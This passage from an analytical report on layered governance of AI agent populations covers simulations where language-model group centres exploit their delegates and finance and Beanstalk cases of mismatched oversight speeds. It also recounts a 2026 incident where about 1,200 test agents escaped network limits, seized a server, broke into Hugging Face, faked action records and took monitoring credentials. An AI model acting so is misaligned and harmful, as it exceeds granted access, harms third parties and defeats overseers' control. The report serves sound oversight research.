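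A centre can take more than all of the gains from working as a group, because exploitation can leave its delegates worse off than they would be alone. In an honest group of seven, the members together save 2.4 a round compared with acting alone. The centre saves 0.86, or 36% of the total, and each of the six delegates saves 0.26. If the centre exploits all six, it gains 3.26, or 136% of the total, and each delegate loses 0.14. In the simulations that began with one centre for everyone, delegates as a group ended up worse off in four out of five cases. In all five of the other simulations, they ended up better off, although the centres still took most of the gains.

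The difference between the two starts is suggestive, but there were only five pairs of simulations, and the decisions within each one depended on one another. The instructions also told the agents to maximise their own payoff and described exploitation neutrally, as an "alternative treatment". The results therefore show what these agents do when told to pursue their own interest. Agents instructed to serve their members might behave better.

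#### Two models in the same position

To see whether the model matters, the researchers gave the same decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model. Sol saw everything that Luna had seen in each case except Luna's own choice and reasoning. Both models almost always volunteered to be a centre, Luna in 97% of 4,551 cases and Sol in 99%. They differed much more in how they used the position:

| Size of the centre's group | Luna began new exploitation | Sol began new exploitation |
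|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 members | 20.8% | 31.5% |
| More than 7 members | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| All 1,988 decisions | 31.8% | 41.8% |

Both models exploited delegates more often in groups above the limit, as the theory suggests. But they also did so in groups of three to seven, where the threat of exit should have stopped them. When Luna exploited, it chose 82% of the available delegates, compared with 74% for Sol.

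The researchers replayed decisions from Luna's simulations, so Sol's answers had no effect on what happened next. A population of Sol agents might have formed different groups and faced different choices. The comparison therefore shows that a more capable model can be a worse centre in the same position, but it does not show what would happen if that model were in charge from the start.

### Why replaceable members weaken the threat to leave

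The formula for the largest group assumes that a departed member's place stays empty. In the simulations, the place was often filled again, because free agents were always looking for a group and an agent that had left a centre could later return. Before each later choice of group, that agent had a 50% chance of regaining the option to return.

This appears in the models' explanations. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the explanations by theme in the 440 cases where Sol exploited a delegate and Luna did not. Luna's explanations were mostly about the lasting rise in the fee (67% of their content, compared with 3% of Sol's). Sol's were mostly about turnover and the members who would stay or replace those who left (65%, compared with 15% of Luna's). A model's explanation may not give the real reason for its choice, but Sol's reasoning reveals a weakness in the theory.

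The size of the weakness follows from the same equations, in a calculation that is also the report's own. If a departed member's place is refilled, the centre's loss stops at that point instead of lasting for the rest of the game. Exploitation stops being profitable only if the place stays empty for at least 200 rounds in a group of seven, or 14 rounds in a group of three. If the place is refilled after a single epoch of five rounds, exploitation is profitable in every group that is worth joining. The simulations lasted only 100 rounds, so the upper limit of seven probably never applied to the game that the agents were playing.

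A newcomer offsets the centre's loss only if it would not have joined otherwise. If three free agents were going to join anyway, a centre that has driven one delegate away still ends up one member short. Sol may therefore have overestimated how easily it could make up for its losses. But the loss is offset if the exploited delegate returns, which the simulations allowed.

Exit would be more effective if all the delegates left for good whenever the centre exploited any one of them. A centre that exploited anyone would then do best to exploit everyone at once, since it would lose them all anyway. By this report's calculation, exit would deter even that in groups of up to 48 members, instead of seven. The delegates would need to know what happened to one another, but in the simulations each delegate saw only its own treatment by the centre, and agents outside the group saw nothing. A public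 record of exploitation would help, but it would need reliable identities, or a centre could start again under a new name.

An upper layer could also punish the centre directly. With perfect detection, a fine of about 2.1 for each exploited delegate at the end of the lock-in period would remove the profit from exploitation, regardless of the group's size or how quickly newcomers arrived. That is about twice the fee a group pays in a single round. A small, certain penalty can therefore deter exploitation where the threat of leaving cannot, but only if somebody can collect it. A single owner can, and a federation can write that power into its agreement, but in an open network a centre could refuse to pay.

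### Are many centres independent if they run on one model?

Every centre in the ten simulations ran on the same model, Luna. A delegate that left an exploitative centre could only join another centre running Luna, act alone or try to become a centre itself. If all centres exploit their delegates, agents that leave one group can join another, so each centre gains newcomers who partly replace the delegates it loses.

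The number of centres is then a poor guide to how well a population can withstand a bad one. Suppose each of five centres has a 30% chance of exploiting its members in a given epoch. If they decide independently, all five will do so at the same time in about one epoch out of 400. If they always decide alike, all five will do so in three epochs out of ten. *The Delegation Dilemma* therefore distinguishes structural polycentricity (authority is divided among several centres) from behavioural diversity (the centres act differently in similar situations).

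The paper does not measure how alike several copies of Luna are, but it does compare Luna with Sol. They agreed on whether to exploit in 66% of cases. Given how often each exploited, they would have agreed about 53% of the time if their choices had been unrelated. The two models are somewhat alike, but an agent could still gain by moving from a centre that runs on one to a centre that runs on the other. Their 96% agreement on whether to volunteer is less informative, because two models that nearly always volunteer will agree that often by chance.

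Other evidence suggests that models from different companies can share mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim, Garg and others of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. *The Delegation Dilemma* also cites *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang and colleagues found that different models gave similar answers to open-ended prompts. These results make it more plausible that different models would also behave similarly as a centre, but they don't establish it, because neither concerns the use of power over others.

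Even models that start out different can lose their independence by relying on the same records. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues conclude that a mixture of models can limit the spread of an error but can't be relied on to prevent it.

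A designer could measure how independent the agents are before relying on exit. With the replay method used for Sol, the designer could give the same decisions to several copies of Luna and to a mixture of models, then compare how often the agents in each group exploit at the same time. The test would also need to vary the instructions, because two owners may give the same model very different goals.

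The appropriate response to this result depends on who governs the agents. A single owner can assign different models to different centres. A federation can require its members to disclose which models they use. In an open network, nobody can verify which model a centre uses, so an agent that leaves one centre cannot reliably determine whether the next one uses the same model.

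## How does layering fail when speeds are mismatched?

In July 2026, OpenAI had all the powers of a single owner over its agents, but it took more than a week to discover that they had broken into another company's systems, and several more weeks to publish new rules. Stock markets had similar trouble earlier, because trading programs have long acted faster than the people who supervise them. Four cases, three of them from finance, show how one layer can be too fast or too slow for the others.

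### A five-second pause in a falling market

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then recovered most of the loss that afternoon. The official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, is by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate US futures and securities. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

| Time (New York) | Event |
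|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund manager's program starts to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4 billion |
| 2:41 pm | High-frequency traders, who have been buying these contracts, begin to sell them aggressively |
| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange's own program stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| From about 2:45 pm | Buyers disappear from many individual shares |
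| 2:51 pm | The fund manager's program stops selling |

Most of these times come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the selling program's one rule, which was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second, passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

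A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading, including resales. Total volume then settles at

10,000 / (1 − 0.09*m*)

The volume is about 18,000 contracts a minute with *m* = 5 and 100,000 with *m* = 10, and it grows without limit when *m* is above about 11. The program's feedback gain therefore depended on how other traders behaved, which its rule did not account for.

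The exchange's pause interrupted the loop. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price rose by more than 40 points, or nearly 4%, in the three minutes after trading resumed. The fund manager's program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause, even as the market rose. The pause therefore worked by giving buyers time to return rather than by removing the seller, although a single event can't show that the price would have kept falling without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

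Individual shares had no such protection. Where buyers had withdrawn, some orders could be matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at. The market as a whole had an automatic halt, but the fall was too small to trigger it. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

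The next layer above the trading programs consisted of human regulators. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they released preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, 12 and 147 days after a crash that unfolded in minutes. No regulator could have studied the evidence and written a rule while prices were falling, so the fault was the lack of a layer between the trading programs and the regulators.

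Regulators filled that gap in stages. In June 2010 they began a trial that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a second trial, Limit Up-Limit Down, and more sensitive halts for the whole market, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. The slow layer took two years to produce Limit Up-Limit Down, but the rule itself works in seconds. It sets a band around each security's recent price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

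### When hundreds of safeguards act at once

The new rule faced a severe test on Monday, 24 August 2015. Before the market opened at 9:30 am, the E-Mini had already fallen 5%, the most its own rules allowed, according to the SEC's *Research Note* (2015).

Many of the securities in trouble that morning were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and themselves trade like a share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth.

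InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened at 9:30, because other safeguards delayed them. Professional traders often didn't know what the funds' holdings were worth, and many withdrew. Fund prices then fell fast enough to move outside their permitted bands, and Limit Up-Limit Down halted trading 1,278 times. By one estimate in Markets Media, about 85% of the day's halts were in exchange-traded funds. Some halts came within a minute of trading opening or resuming, according to ICI, the funds' trade association.

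Each safeguard worked as intended, but a halt removes a price that somebody else may need. Suppose a fund holds 100 shares, each halted 1% of the time, independently of the others. All 100 prices are then available only 37% of the time. If each share is halted 5% of the time, the figure falls below 1%. Halts that do little harm to individual shares can therefore make a fund very hard to price when many happen together.

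Missing prices were only part of the explanation. A large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung sharply, although those shares had opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy found that halts followed a surge in trading combined with a shortage of willing buyers and sellers. Funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to be halted. This suggests that a safeguard for single securities was responding to a disturbance in the whole market, which halting one fund at a time could not correct.

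The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that SEC staff blamed opening procedures and trading rules for making the disorder worse. The failure was between safeguards at the same level, because no layer coordinated when trading reopened. Seventeen months later, in January 2017, the SEC approved a change that made other exchanges wait to resume trading a security until its home exchange had reopened it.

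The pool of processors could have the same problem. If the usage review paused one team's agents, other teams that needed their results might keep resending their requests. The review would then flag those teams for overuse and pause them too. Before pausing a team, the review should check which other jobs depend on that team's work.

### A rule change that took one transaction

Beanstalk was a set of programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain, that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Depositors received votes in proportion to the assets they put in. If a proposal passed, its code ran automatically and could move everybody's deposits. An ordinary vote lasted a week, but an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after one day.

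On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to Beanstalk whose code would transfer its deposits to the attacker. Anyone could have read it during the following day. On 17 April, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion and deposited it, which gave them more than two-thirds of the votes. They then passed the proposal, took the deposits and repaid the loans, all in one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, of which the attacker kept less than $80 million.

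The attacker used flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender can safely lend without security. Beanstalk's voting rule was based on the assumption that large depositors had a lasting interest in the system, but the attacker's interest lasted only as long as the transaction.

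As a safeguard, Beanstalk required one day's notice before a vote. But nobody had time to respond to the result, because gaining the votes, casting them and carrying out the decision all happened at once. The fault was in the layer that changed the rules, which could act as quickly as an ordinary payment, while the members who were supposed to check it needed hours or days.

#### What a delay prevents

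One remedy is to make every approved change wait, perhaps for two days, before its code runs. Members can use that time to read the change, withdraw their deposits or veto it. The delay has to be longer than members take to notice and respond. If they check approved changes once a day and need 12 hours to organise a veto, the delay should be at least 36 hours.

A delay also defeats flash loans if votes count only when the deposit behind them stays locked until the change takes effect. The attacker would then need an ordinary loan. Interest would be a weak deterrent, since borrowing $1 billion for two days at 10% a year costs only about $550,000. A greater obstacle would be the lender's demand for security worth at least as much as the loan.

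If voters can withdraw their deposits immediately after voting, a delay alone doesn't cancel votes cast with borrowed deposits. The system also needs to base voting power on deposits held before the proposal appeared, or recount voting power before carrying the proposal out. Neither method stops a wealthy attacker who is willing to hold a majority for longer.

#### What a delay costs in an emergency

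The same delay holds up urgent repairs. If a fault costs the members $1 million an hour and they approve a repair at once, a two-day delay costs them another $48 million. During the delay, people who would exploit the fault can also learn about it by reading the proposed repair.

Designers can reduce this cost by giving a small group the power to stop the system quickly, but not to change its rules or move its assets. If the group stops the faulty program within an hour, the direct loss is about $1 million, and the repair can wait the full two days. Members still can't use the system while it is stopped, and the group might stop it for bad reasons, so the power to stop should end automatically. Beanstalk's emergency rule instead gave a large enough majority full control after a shorter wait.

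### Twelve hundred agents and one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a task in an environment without direct internet access. The agents could install software from a shared server, and they began leaving one another messages on it. Eventually they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

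The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents on the shared server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, a team inside OpenAI notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on duty discover the messages but advise that the test need not stop |
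| 5 July | After the server fails, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken in |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert and begins to stop the test five and a half hours later |
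| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its plan for faster monitoring and response |

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what the agents did during the main week and found that about 1,200 had used the main message board. About 700 of those had taken part in the attack. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, about one every six seconds. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message.

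OpenAI's response was far slower. The alert of 19 July came eight days after the first disclosure of data from Hugging Face's systems, and it concerned activity on OpenAI's own servers. The new rules came more than six weeks after the break-in began. OpenAI took emergency measures sooner, including blocking the test and restricting the agents' network access on 20 July.

#### An alert without a decision

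The alert of 27 June matters more than these averages because it came two weeks before the break-in. Staff on duty investigated and found agents using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they did not stop the test. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board, or understand its importance, when staff repaired the server in early July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

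The failure was therefore between the staff who saw the alert and those who could have changed the test. OpenAI began to stop the test 22 days after that first alert, and almost all of that time came after detection, so more frequent monitoring alone would not have fixed the problem.

The repairs of early July closed known flaws in the server, but they also left the agents' reasons for breaking out in place. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Replacing those tasks was a job for a slower layer with authority over the test.

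Wijk and colleagues add that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. The difference affects what a slower layer should change, because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the reason for the attack if the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program.

OpenAI had also switched off some fast layers so that the test would show the models' full abilities. Its products normally include programs that block dangerous requests, instructions to stay within bounds, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

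OpenAI's upper layers did not end the attack either. Many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

#### A different default

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. At July's average rate, the agents would have exchanged about 570 messages in that hour. The message board was much quieter at first, so a pause that fast could have come when only a few dozen agents had joined.

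OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. OpenAI has also changed the default, which may matter more. A serious alert should now lead to a pause unless somebody can explain it, whereas in June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. But false alarms will interrupt legitimate work, and staff may start dismissing alerts if there are too many.

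#### Why one incident does not test layering

The incident shows that a large group of agents can act together while the people overseeing them are still working out what is happening. It does not show which arrangement of layers would have prevented this. OpenAI names several causes that occurred together, including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and nobody ran the same agents with faster review or a different rule for stopping the test.

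Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how well the safeguards worked or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. There is also no count of similar attempts that a fast layer stopped before they became incidents. OpenAI's comparison with its product safeguards comes closest to a test, but it changed what the agents were told and the software around them, not how quickly an upper layer responded.

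A proper test would run the same agents many times in a sealed copy of the environment. A review could stop the agents after an hour in some runs, and after a day or a week in others. Researchers could then compare how many agents joined a forbidden activity and how much legitimate work the review interrupted at each delay.

### Five signs of mismatched speeds

A designer can check for five kinds of failure before adding agents or layers. In the table, "documented" means the failure happened in at least one of the four cases, and "inferred" means it follows from a model or an argument.

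| Sign | What to check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late signals | Whether a harmful practice can spread through the population before a layer with the power to stop it responds | Documented in 2026, when OpenAI took 22 days after an alert to begin stopping the test |
| Excessive correction | Whether one correction creates the conditions for a larger one | Documented in 2010 for a trading program; inferred for governance layers from the models of gain and delay |
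| Two layers acting on the same variable | Whether one layer's action distorts or removes what another layer measures | Documented in 2015 for safeguards at the same level; inferred for layers one above the other |
| Emergency powers that do not expire | Who ends the power, and whether its holder can extend it | Inferred; none of the four cases shows harm from such a power |
| A slow layer captured by a fast one | Whether anyone can gain votes, editing rights or control of records faster than others can object | Documented in 2022 at Beanstalk; inferred for AI agents that change the rules above them |

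For late signals, *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a useful measure, the time an error takes to reach half the agents. A designer could compare it with the longest time a layer needs to notice a problem and act on it. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well the measure predicts failures.

Part of the evidence on emergency powers points the other way. In 2015, some trading halts ended before traders had the prices they needed, and trading stopped again almost immediately.

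Capture can also affect the records that an upper layer relies on. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Most of these fakes were small trials of the method. By 19 July, agents had obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, although OpenAI does not report that they disabled it. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Bisconti and colleagues warn that a supervising model may share the weaknesses of the agents it supervises.

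Fixing one of these failures can cause another. For example, a longer delay before rule changes makes capture harder but also slows repairs, while faster review catches problems sooner but may overcorrect. Designers should therefore repeat all five checks after changing the speed of any layer.
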